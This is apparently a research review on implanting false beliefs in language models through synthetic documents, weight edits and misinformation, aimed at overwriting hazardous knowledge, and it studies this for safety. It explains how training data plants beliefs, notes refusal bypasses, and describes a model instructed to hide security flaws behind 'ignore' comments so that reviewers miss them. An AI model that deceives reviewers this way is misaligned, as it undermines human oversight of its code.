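The most important factor is prior plausibility, which is how believable the falsehood was to the model before training. Wang and colleagues compared three categories of falsehood, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth, subtle technical falsehoods. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its pretraining data ends.

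| Category | What the falsehood conflicts with | Example of a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the pretraining data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before knowledge cutoff | Reports of a particular event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
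| Egregious | Basic knowledge of the world | New Zealand has a third main island between the other two |

Wang and colleagues found that SDF worked for all but the most implausible falsehoods. Scores on Generative Distinguish fell steadily as the falsehoods became harder to believe.

Success at implanting events after the cutoff is weak evidence about overwriting, because the model had never learned a conflicting fact. The 450°F cake falsehood is in the egregious category, so it is one of the harder ones to implant. A wrong technical detail about a hazardous topic is probably closer to the Roman concrete example.

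Developers can also measure plausibility in advance. For each of 24 falsehoods, Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability an untrained model gave the false option in a two-way choice. The logarithm of this probability predicted how well SDF would work, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between falsehoods on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less. A developer could therefore test several candidate falsehoods and pick the one to which the model already gives the highest probability, although this is only a rough guide because it rests on 24 examples.

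Implausible falsehoods are harder to implant, as the distrust account predicted. But the retrieval account predicts nearly the same result, because an implausible falsehood usually competes with a fact that was common in the pretraining data.

### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues found that belief in the more plausible falsehoods usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept increasing with more. When they trained for the same number of steps but repeated a smaller set of documents, they implanted plausible falsehoods just as well. But for an egregious falsehood, that programmers routinely skip code below an "ignore" comment, the Open-Ended Belief score fell from 80% to 50% when the set shrank from 40,000 documents to 2,000.

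Document variety matters mainly for indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the falsehood directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the falsehood in related reasoning. The failed-integration account predicts this result, which also agrees with what O'Neill and colleagues found in small models.

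It also helps to explain an odd result from Wang and colleagues. On Generative Distinguish, training on a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on a million tokens of revised documents. This test uses direct questions about the falsehood, so it would not show the benefit of variety.

The more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each belief. In early experiments, its models also stated the belief reliably when asked, but the belief often had no visible effect on other tasks. The question of how models use an implanted falsehood in their reasoning needs separate evidence.

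Synthetic documents implant a falsehood more effectively when they agree with the universe context and state its claims directly. When Slocum and colleagues started from poor documents and improved one feature at a time, these two changes produced the largest gains, and making the documents look more realistic helped much less. Before training, Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

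Slocum and colleagues found that it also made no difference whether the documents named famous people and institutions as sources, invented ones, or none at all. This counts against the prediction that credible-looking documents would weaken the original fact's influence, although the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that models do learn to trust more reliable sources. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

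Larger models don't seem to resist implanted falsehoods any better. Wang and colleagues found that belief was roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing ability, even for egregious falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues tested six falsehoods on models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and belief stayed level or rose with size. Knowing about SDF didn't protect a model either. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article before implanting the falsehoods, and it believed them just as strongly.

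These are decent signs that SDF will keep working, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that more advanced models might recover the original fact by examining their own beliefs or by drawing on a more robust picture of the world.

### How long an implanted falsehood lasts

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a year before SDF, Sun, Miller and colleagues studied how quickly models forget false facts. They wrote five paragraphs that contradicted common knowledge, each with a few surprising keywords, and mixed 200 rewordings of each into the fine-tuning data of a model with 8 billion weights.

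After the last rewording, they kept training the model on other text and tracked its perplexity on the keywords:

PPL = exp[−(1/k) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

The sum covers only the k keywords, so this is the exponential of the average training loss on those words. A low value means the model still assigns them high probability. The model retained many of the keywords after 10,000 further training steps, and as few as ten presentations left some trace. It forgot two other versions much faster, one that used the same keywords in sensible statements and one that jumbled the words at random.

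Facts that contradict common knowledge last a long time, even though implausible falsehoods are the hardest to implant. These results are compatible because Sun and colleagues measured whether the model could still complete the false text, not whether it would prefer the falsehood to the original fact after seeing both. A model could complete the text perfectly and still prefer the original fact.

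Sun and colleagues also compared the weight changes that stored a false fact with those from the other training. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.003 (1 would mean the same direction), which could explain why later training left the false facts in place. If overwriting also changes the weights in directions unrelated to those that store the original fact, the original could survive for the same reason, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning didn't weaken beliefs implanted by SDF.

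Training on surprising text can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning that vermilion is the colour most associated with joy, a model also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water. This leakage was common when the model had given the keyword (here, "vermilion") a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and rare above that. So if an overwritten model writes "450" in an unexpected place, the number may just have become more likely wherever a temperature could go, and the model isn't necessarily reasoning from the falsehood.

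### System prompts and direct edits to weights

The simplest alternative to SDF is to state the falsehood in the system prompt, which is text that a developer puts at the start of every conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the original fact remains in the model in full.

Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt worked at least as well as SDF for plausible falsehoods but much worse for egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each falsehood and kept the best. The prompted models used the falsehoods in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. Also giving the prompt to an SDF model didn't reliably help, and it considerably weakened belief in the egregious falsehoods.

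Researchers can also edit the weights directly. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, explain the idea with ROME, an early method that changes one fact at a time. ROME treats a weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a lookup table. The network turns the subject of a sentence, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake", into a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, from which later layers produce "350". To change the answer, ROME finds a value v that would lead to "450" and adds this to the matrix:

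Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying out gives (W + Δ)k = v, so the edited matrix returns the false value for that key. Unlike the SDF loss, this edit directly replaces something that produced the original answer. But it changes what the matrix returns for any other key that overlaps with k, and the damage builds up over many edits.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) limits this damage. It collects the keys of facts that should stay the same, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia, in a matrix K₀. It then allows only changes Δ to the weight matrix W for which ΔK₀ = 0. Since (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, the edited matrix returns the same values as before for those facts. In practice this is approximate, because the keys leave few directions completely unused, and the method also treats barely used directions as unused.

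Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to short factual statements in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Afterwards, the false answer was more probable than the original in 99% of cases, up from 8%, and in 94% when they reworded the prompt. But the score for neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89% to 68%. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these figures closely, but found that AlphaEdit worked less consistently on newer models and that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

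AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every test when Slocum and colleagues used it to implant falsehoods as detailed as those in SDF. The method needs each fact as a short sentence with a subject and an object, so they had to split every universe context into many of these. The model couldn't connect sentences that were too short to the others, but with longer sentences the key included information about the surrounding words, so the edit attached the falsehood to those words as well as to the subject.

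AlphaEdit's protection of the model's other knowledge may also make it less effective at implanting a falsehood. An edit about cake temperature leaves the model's other knowledge of baking in place, and much of that knowledge still supports 350°F. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each sentence, but the results did not consistently improve.

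## What models do with retractions and warnings

Developers can tell a language model that a claim is false either in the prompt or in its training text. A statement in the prompt usually affects the model's response, though the model often draws the wrong conclusion from it. Training on a similar statement can leave the model treating the claim as true.

### Withdrawing evidence in the prompt

In the simplest task of *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026), a model chooses among three candidates with scores such as 7, 9 and 5. It must pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The prompt first gives priority to candidate B, and the model picks B. The next message withdraws B's priority and repeats the question. The right answer is now the candidate with the highest score, which may still be B.

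Ten open-weight models all answered correctly before the retraction. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. When one reason for an answer was retracted, they often dropped the answer even though it was still correct. In some of the written reasoning, the model treated the candidate that had lost priority as disqualified and compared only the other two.

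This is nearly the opposite of the continued influence effect, because these models gave up conclusions that the remaining evidence still supported. On two tests of formal logic, the models again did worse when the answer should stay the same, but on a test of tracking changing situations, they did slightly worse when the answer should change.

Giving a short reason before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Asking the models to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points on average across the four tests. Fine-tuning on a test raised accuracy on its unchanged-answer cases by 32 to 53 points, but fine-tuning on the candidate task improved the other three tests by only 2 to 6 points. Park and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or just the patterns of each task.

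Other models keep answers they should abandon. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that weakened the case for a conclusion they had accepted. When the right answer changed from yes to no, GPT-5.1 got it right only 3.5% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear what determines whether a model abandons too much or too little.

### Old information that interferes with new

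A prompt can also replace old information with new. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models could report the latest values of several items after a prompt had updated them repeatedly. As the number of updates increased, the models' wrong answers shifted towards much earlier values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that, in all 39 models tested, old values disrupted memory for new ones more than new values disrupted memory for old ones. People learning pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern. Telling a model to ignore the earlier values helps only slightly, according to *Learning to Forget* (2026).

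In those tests, both the old and the new values are in the prompt. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) comes closer to overwriting, because the old information comes from pretraining. The prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, and the researchers measure how much probability the model still assigns to words that fit the usual one. They found interference in all 11 model settings they tested, and it could occur even when the model answered correctly. It was generally stronger where the model more strongly preferred the familiar meaning. This fits the retrieval account's prediction about facts that were common in pretraining, although the new meaning here was only in the prompt, not trained into the weights.

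Telling a model to avoid a concept also keeps that concept active. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested how easily a concept could be detected in a model's activations. It was easiest to detect when the prompt simply mentioned it, somewhat harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that an instruction not to mention something can make it more accessible to the model immediately afterwards.

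### Asking a model to correct mistakes

A model can follow a mistake in its prompt even on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong equations to 400 maths questions, presented as the user's initial thoughts. In one question, the user calculates the area of a canal's cross-section by multiplying its depth by the difference between its top and bottom widths, instead of by their average. The researchers scored each model only on questions it had solved without the wrong equation.

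GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98% to 86%, and the largest Llama 3.2 model's fell from 96% to 57%. Instructing the models to point out and correct errors raised these figures to only 88% and 69%, and made a few models less accurate. Even with this instruction, the models corrected the equation properly in only 48.25% of cases. They offered a faulty correction in another 34.75% and didn't try in 17%. Models trained to reason at length also lost between 4% and 20% of their original accuracy despite the instruction. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

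Feng and colleagues inserted correct equations at different points in the models' reasoning and found that these corrections helped most at the start, before errors had built up. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about a thousand examples that began with a correction brought its accuracy to 96%.

These models had the right knowledge but didn't use it. Similarly, an overwritten model may still store the original fact even when it uses the falsehood. The results also suggest that reminders help less than the retrieval account implied. A detailed warning roughly halved people's reliance on misinformation, but an explicit instruction helped most of these models much less.

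Models don't always follow misleading information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which models grading answers often ignored a wrong reference answer. It also describes work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which such graders moved towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them.

### Training on documents that deny a claim

Ordinary training data already includes some corrections, such as retraction notices for scientific papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. The models may never have been trained on some of the notices, so these errors don't show that training on a notice has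 no effect.

A controlled experiment in *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) removes that doubt. The researchers fine-tuned models on documents that presented an invented claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, along with prominent warnings that it was false. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. They use the term "negation neglect" for this tendency to believe claims from documents that label them as false.

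When the documents also stated the true fact, belief still reached about 40%. Belief stayed near zero only when the negation was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the race".

Models recognise the claim as false when they read similar documents in a prompt instead of being trained on them. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) summarises Mayne and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning has a built-in tendency to make models represent the claims as true. On this account, a solution consistent with the warnings exists, but it is unstable and further training moves the model away from it.

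The training loss may explain this. Suppose a document begins with a warning and then describes Sheeran's victory in several paragraphs. A model that has learned that Sheeran won will predict those paragraphs well, whether or not the warning affects its predictions. But if the text reads "Sheeran did not win", a model that assigns a high probability to "won" will predict it badly, and training will correct the model. This is only a plausible reading of the results. Penman raises the related possibility that the warnings make up too small a share of the text.

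Slocum and colleagues had already seen a version of the effect with SDF. They began every document with a disclaimer that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second disclaimer also listed the false parts. Both weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. More eye-catching disclaimers, including one that labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Models easily detected the disclaimers when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

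The two studies don't agree completely. The claim that Sheeran won a gold medal is surely an egregious falsehood, yet the warnings in Mayne and colleagues' experiment hardly reduced belief in it. The studies used different models, documents and warnings, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### What makes a warning work

A warning can be made more effective by training the model to play a role. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the false beliefs. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective. Similarly, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowingly Wrong*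 that a model believes a falsehood less deeply when it is instructed to assert it than when the falsehood is presented as part of a coherent story.

Penman changes the training process instead of the documents. His method, Goggles, adds small networks that adjust the gradients before they change the model's weights. Penman gave a copy of the model a prompt explaining that certain documents were fictional. He then trained the networks so that a model trained on those documents without the explanation would answer like the copy. He could then apply the networks to new documents without retraining them. The table shows how often a model with 8 billion weights treated invented claims as false.

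| Subject of the claims | Plain documents | Documents with warnings | Plain documents with Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The written warnings hardly helped in this model either, but it could learn that the claims were fictional when the gradients carried that information. Penman tested only one small model, and the networks must be retrained for each new model.

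In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) got better results from written corrections. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,611 false claims, each paired with a fact-checker's correction, mixed with a much larger set of truthful questions and answers. Afterwards, the models rejected an average of 76% of 200 other false claims, up from 46%. These models were trained to answer a false claim with a correction, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models were trained to continue documents that mostly described the claim as true. Raza and colleagues measured how well the models reject misinformation in general, so their results don't show whether the models came to treat the particular claims in their training data as false.

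Developers can also rewrite the claim itself. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. This agrees with the result for negation inside the sentence, since in both cases the model never has to predict a plain statement of the false claim.

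### Correcting a falsehood by further training

After training a model on a falsehood, developers might try to correct it by training on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu tested this by training a small Qwen model on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and then on true statements about the same countries. Afterwards, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons.

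The next test used the model's knowledge in a game. A board shows eight cities, one of which is the right capital. The model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is in certain groups of four, and a fixed rule picks a city from its answers. The corrected model's answers led to the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had trained on true statements throughout scored 88.4% after the same correction.

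The model gives the right fact but fails to use it. Only 25 of the 825 games ended with the false capital, so there is little sign that the false capitals still influenced its answers. The model also did badly on questions whose answer was the same for the true and the false capital, so the first round of training seems to have damaged its ability to answer this kind of question. Without a separate count of answers that matched the falsehood, the researchers could easily have mistaken this damage for residual influence.

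The damage also depended on how Tian and Rizoiu had introduced the falsehoods. The 10.8% came from a model whose first round of training replaced the true statements with false ones. When they kept the true statements and added the false ones, the corrected model scored 82.7% in the game. The two versions also differed in other ways, which Tian and Rizoiu plan to vary one at a time. They tried corrections on Llama and Gemma models too, but these lost much of their ability to play even when all their training had been truthful.

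### Denying the original fact or replacing it

These results suggest that developers should be careful about mentioning the original fact in training documents. In the cake example, they could write documents that treat 450°F as normal and never mention 350°F, or documents that describe the old 350°F advice in detail and say it is wrong. If negation neglect applies here, training on the second kind would reinforce 350°F despite the denial.

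This is an inference, because Mayne and colleagues used claims the model hardly believed at the start, whereas an overwritten model has already learned the original fact. Denial might weaken an existing belief even if it fails to prevent a new one. None of these experiments tested whether denying a particular fact the model had already learned reduces that fact's influence.

In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, naming the true fact prevented a little under 60% of the increase in belief. This roughly parallels the warehouse experiment, where the arson explanation helped students more than a plain correction did. But those students relied on the misinformation even though they remembered the correction, whereas the models came to assert the denied claim itself.

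The replacement in Mayne and colleagues' experiment also had the advantage of being true, so pretraining would usually have supported it. In overwriting, the replacement is false and has to compete with the true fact that pretraining supports. SDF documents, however, present the replacement as their main claim thousands of times, which should help it considerably.

The failed-integration account predicts that documents explaining the conflict between the two temperatures should work better than documents mentioning only the new one. These results suggest that this may depend on the wording. Models seem to learn a denial when it is in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F." A warning at the top of a page about the old recipe is separate from the claim, so it may be less effective. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on each version, and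 on documents that omit 350°F, then comparing how often the copies' inferences rely on the old figure.

Teaching a model to deny hazardous knowledge has another problem even when it works, because the denial can reveal the fact. For example, the answer "cakes don't bake at 350°F" still gives the user the number. Goggles has the same problem because it teaches a model to repeat the content and call it fictional. A user who suspects that the denial or the fictional label is wrong would then have the original fact.

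## Experiments that overwrote hazardous knowledge

Two teams have trained models on false information about dangerous subjects, with nearly opposite results. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that their models almost always gave the false version after this training. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar that August and found no convincing benefit. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ so much.

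### False answers on four dangerous topics

Wang and colleagues used SDF to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on documents containing false information about four topics: a toxin, an illegal drug, an improvised weapon and entry to a secure laboratory. The trained models at first refused to help with these topics. When the researchers bypassed the refusals, the models almost always gave the false information instead of what they had learned in pretraining.

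With a second way of bypassing refusals, the trained models gave the false version every time. This method failed on the original model, so there was no baseline. Because it worked only after the training, the training may have weakened refusals a little. A safety benchmark score also dropped slightly, from 0.96 to 0.9.

This is good evidence that a falsehood can displace the original fact in direct answers, at least in this model, but weaker evidence that the model believed the falsehood. Wang and colleagues published an example of a false answer, and most adults would see at once that the instructions couldn't work. SDF generally did badly at making the model believe very implausible claims when it could compare them with the truth. Overwriting is also meant to mislead people, and an obviously wrong answer is unlikely to do that.

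The same team found another case, like the false law of gravity, in which a model acted on a claim that it could identify as false. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and used SDF to teach it that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments to its code. Yet it scored near zero on Generative Distinguish for this claim, which means it identified the claim as false when shown both versions. The overwritten models might similarly have given false instructions that they could still identify as false.

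### What Wang and colleagues left untested

Wang and colleagues call these demonstrations simplified, and they list several open questions about using the method to prevent misuse:

- whether a model that can use tools would still be able to help with the dangerous topic
- whether malicious users could check the model's answers against each other or against other sources, or get the knowledge in some other way
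- whether the false beliefs and the model's safety would hold up in long deployments, where an agent regularly receives outside information and may gradually correct itself
- whether the falsehoods make the model less reliable on harmless neighbouring topics (a first check on college chemistry found no drop)

They also suggest a stricter test, in which researchers fine-tune the model to tell implanted falsehoods from true beliefs and check whether it still fails.

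Most of these gaps are where residual influence would be likely to appear. Wang and colleagues asked for the dangerous information directly, and in the warehouse experiments a direct question missed most of the influence. A long task with tools involves many smaller decisions, any of which could depend on the original fact. In the cake example, their test is like asking for a recipe without checking the oven program or the bakery's maintenance budget.

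### Adding misinformation to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 biology papers that the WMDP benchmark's creators had collected as examples of text to unlearn. These include the papers behind the benchmark's biology questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways. In the weakly corrupted version, it replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In the strongly corrupted version, it filled the text with references to high-school cell biology until the result was close to nonsense.

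The researchers then mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining, in which their models train on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They had already filtered hazardous biology out of the rest of the training data. (The labels that O'Brien and colleagues gave the released models describe the corruption as fine-tuning after pretraining, so the timing isn't entirely clear.)

They measured knowledge in two formats. The first was ordinary multiple choice, excluding questions that models could answer from the options alone. In the second, called cloze, the model was given one answer at a time. The researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Guessing would score about 25% in either format.

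Filtering had already removed most of what these tests could detect. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the description that accompanies the released models, gives the scores before any misinformation:

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strongly filtered | 35.37% | 24.44% |

O'Brien and colleagues show the scores of the corrupted models only in a graph. When they trained these models further on real biology text, the models seemed to learn it slightly more slowly than the filtered model, but only when measured with multiple-choice questions. The other tests showed no improvement, and training on the misinformation often raised scores.

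The lack of improvement on cloze is not very informative, because the filtered model was already at chance. Even a model that had learned every falsehood perfectly would score below 25% only if the falsehoods happened to match the wrong options. On multiple choice, the score could have fallen about ten points before reaching chance, so the lack of improvement there is more informative. Neither point explains why scores rose.

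### Did the questions give the answers away?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten papers, though false, made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions. Such hints do exist, since three other models chose the right answer 50% to 55% of the time when they saw only the answer options. All three were right on 405 questions, about 32% of the benchmark. The strongly filtered model scored 49% on these questions and about 35% on the rest, even though it should have known equally little about both.

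But the researchers had left those 405 questions out of their main multiple-choice test. Some hints probably remain, since a question stayed in if any of the three models got it wrong. Still, if hints were the whole problem, the misinformation should have been least effective on multiple choice, where a model can compare the options, yet that was the only format in which it helped.

In a separate check, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. Scores rose by only about two points in both the unfiltered and the filtered model. This suggests that practice with the format doesn't help much, but it doesn't rule out an effect of biology vocabulary. Training a filtered model on as much accurate, harmless biology as there was misinformation would test that better. If its scores rose as much as they did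 with the misinformation, vocabulary would be a good explanation.

In another experiment, the same researchers had Claude rewrite answers to harmful requests so that the answers complied but were incompetent. They trained two small models, of 1.7 billion weights each, on the results, and another model graded the trained models' written answers to 250 new requests. This defence was also largely ineffective, and exploitable answer options can't explain that because the test wasn't multiple choice.

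However, it isn't a clean test of overwriting. The grade depended on both whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded, so a fluent wrong answer may have received partial credit. The requests were also new, so the models would have had to learn to be wrong in general to pass. Wang and colleagues asked about the same topics they had trained their models on.

A simpler possibility, I think, is that some true information survived the rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues point out that false text, "if done correctly", can't teach a model correct facts, but a language model that rewrites thousands of technical papers will probably miss some true facts. Any fact it missed could be new to a filtered model, and might answer a test question. Wang and colleagues' revision step removed such facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe only a single rewrite of each paper.

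### Did the documents contradict each other?

O'Brien and colleagues' second explanation is that they produced the false documents one at a time, with no overall story. Suppose someone rewrote thousands of cake recipes separately, changing the temperature to 450°F in one, 275°F in another and 390°F in a third. Training on them would make the correct 350°F less probable in similar recipes, but the probability would spread over many wrong temperatures, so the model would become uncertain about the temperature without learning a particular false one.

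A universe context prevents this, and Slocum and colleagues' finding that agreement with it greatly strengthened belief supports this explanation.

The misinformation's incoherence explains well why the model didn't learn it, but not why scores rose, because contradictory claims should leave a model guessing. Familiar vocabulary or leftover true facts could explain the rise. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, and more than one could be true.

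### How the two designs compare

| | Wang and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant | Models of 6.9 billion weights that don't follow instructions |
| Original knowledge | Still in the model | Mostly filtered out beforehand |
| False material | A coherent false account of each topic | Separate rewrites of 24,453 papers |
| Scope | Four topics | A whole area of biology |
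| Stage of training | Fine-tuning | Last phase of pretraining |
| Questions | Requests for the information itself, answered in the model's own words | Proxy questions with four set answers |
| Sign of success | The model gives the false version | The score falls below that of filtering alone |

Every difference in the table could contribute to the disagreement, and neither team varied them one at a time. The last row, on measurement, may matter as much as the documents. Wang and colleagues could see whether the model gave the falsehood. O'Brien and colleagues counted only right answers, so their scores don't distinguish a model that believes a falsehood from one that is guessing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that measurement is the core problem in this kind of work.

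Scope is probably the hardest difference to remove. Writing one false story about one topic is fairly easy, but a false version of a whole field needs hundreds of stories that agree with one another. At about $80 per falsehood, the higher price that Slocum and colleagues reported, documents for 1,000 falsehoods would cost around $80,000, less than half of what the WMDP questions and datasets cost. The main difficulty is therefore keeping the stories consistent. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that implanting false information at scale is hard and may need carefully designed documents.

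### What each experiment can show about residual influence

Wang and colleagues' models had learned the original facts, so those facts could in principle have influenced the answers. The test could detect the most obvious influence, a model stating the original fact outright, and it detected almost none. It couldn't detect subtler effects on the model's inferences or show whether the facts were still in the weights.

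O'Brien and colleagues trained misinformation into filtered models, which had little original knowledge that could influence them. These models resemble the students who never read about the paint and gas, so the misinformation had little to correct. The experiment therefore barely tests residual influence, and its negative result isn't evidence that original facts survive overwriting.

It does show why that comparison group is necessary. Models that had never learned most of the relevant facts often gave more right answers after training on misinformation than before. A researcher who saw the same increase in an overwritten model that had learned the facts could easily mistake it for the original knowledge coming back.

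The released models would allow a much better experiment. EleutherAI, the research group that published them, trained the filtered and unfiltered versions identically except for the filtered text. Researchers could implant the same coherent falsehoods in both and ask both the same indirect questions. If only the unfiltered model's answers still reflected the original facts, that would be strong evidence of residual influence. The models don't follow instructions, so they would first need some ordinary assistant training, and the filtered ones may still contain a little of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

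### Related experiments from 2026

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that a second safeguard can improve on filtering. They pretrained models on filtered text and, at intervals, also trained them to assign lower probability to the unwanted material, without giving them any falsehoods. When the target was medical knowledge, a model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The experiment tested how hard it is to teach a model new material, so it doesn't show that suppression would beat a well-designed falsehood. But it suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' poor result came from the misinformation they used, not from adding a second safeguard.

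*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) comes closer to Wang and colleagues' test. Russinovich trained eight models whose weights are public, or would be after release, to refuse hazardous requests as usual but give subtly wrong answers if someone removed their refusals by altering the weights. Seven met the success criteria he had set in advance. Between 51% and 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in models without this training.

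These models were designed to keep the original knowledge. Russinovich deliberately avoided unlearning and used WMDP scores to check that the knowledge was still there. The training answers changed one critical detail and were meant to keep everything else the same, so the original knowledge should still shape most of a wrong answer. This approach differs from SDF, which is intended to make the model believe a falsehood in every context.

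Correct information was still partly recoverable. Without any outside source of truth, Russinovich's tests reconstructed a complete, usable answer to 8.3% of the requests for one model, and recovered considerably more from some other models. The first model's figure rose to 41.7% if the person asking could verify every critical detail. Wang and colleagues had asked whether users could cross-check the answers, and with models trained this way they can, to some extent. Russinovich aimed for the same false value every time because a consistent error is harder to detect by comparing answers.

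A smaller experiment in the same paper raises a question about Wang and colleagues' result, because it shows that something a model learns in ordinary fine-tuning can disappear when someone changes the weights. Russinovich used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. It did so 78% of the time, but only 0.14% of the time after he altered the weights to remove refusals. When he instead simulated that alteration during training, the marker appeared in 0.55% of answers before the real alteration and 99.98% after it.

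Wang and colleagues bypassed refusals without changing the weights, so their test couldn't reveal this kind of failure. A falsehood implanted with SDF might be more durable than a marker phrase, because the model learns it from thousands of varied documents rather than as a fixed reply to certain prompts. But it might still not survive a change to the weights, even if the model keeps giving the false answer when its refusals are bypassed.

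## Whether models reason from the falsehood or from the original fact

In the warehouse experiments, students revealed their reliance on the paint and gas mainly in their answers to indirect questions. The experiments on hazardous topics included no such questions. Slocum and colleagues asked indirect questions about 24 harmless falsehoods, and their study is the closest counterpart so far to the human inference test. After SDF, their models usually reasoned from the falsehood unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The original fact's remaining influence is harder to judge, because the study measured how often the models favored the falsehood and included no model that had never learned the original.

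### Ripple effects of an edited fact

Researchers had already found this problem in models whose weights they had edited directly. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "ripple effects" to mean the other changes that an edit implies. For example, an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change the league he plays in and the country he lives in.

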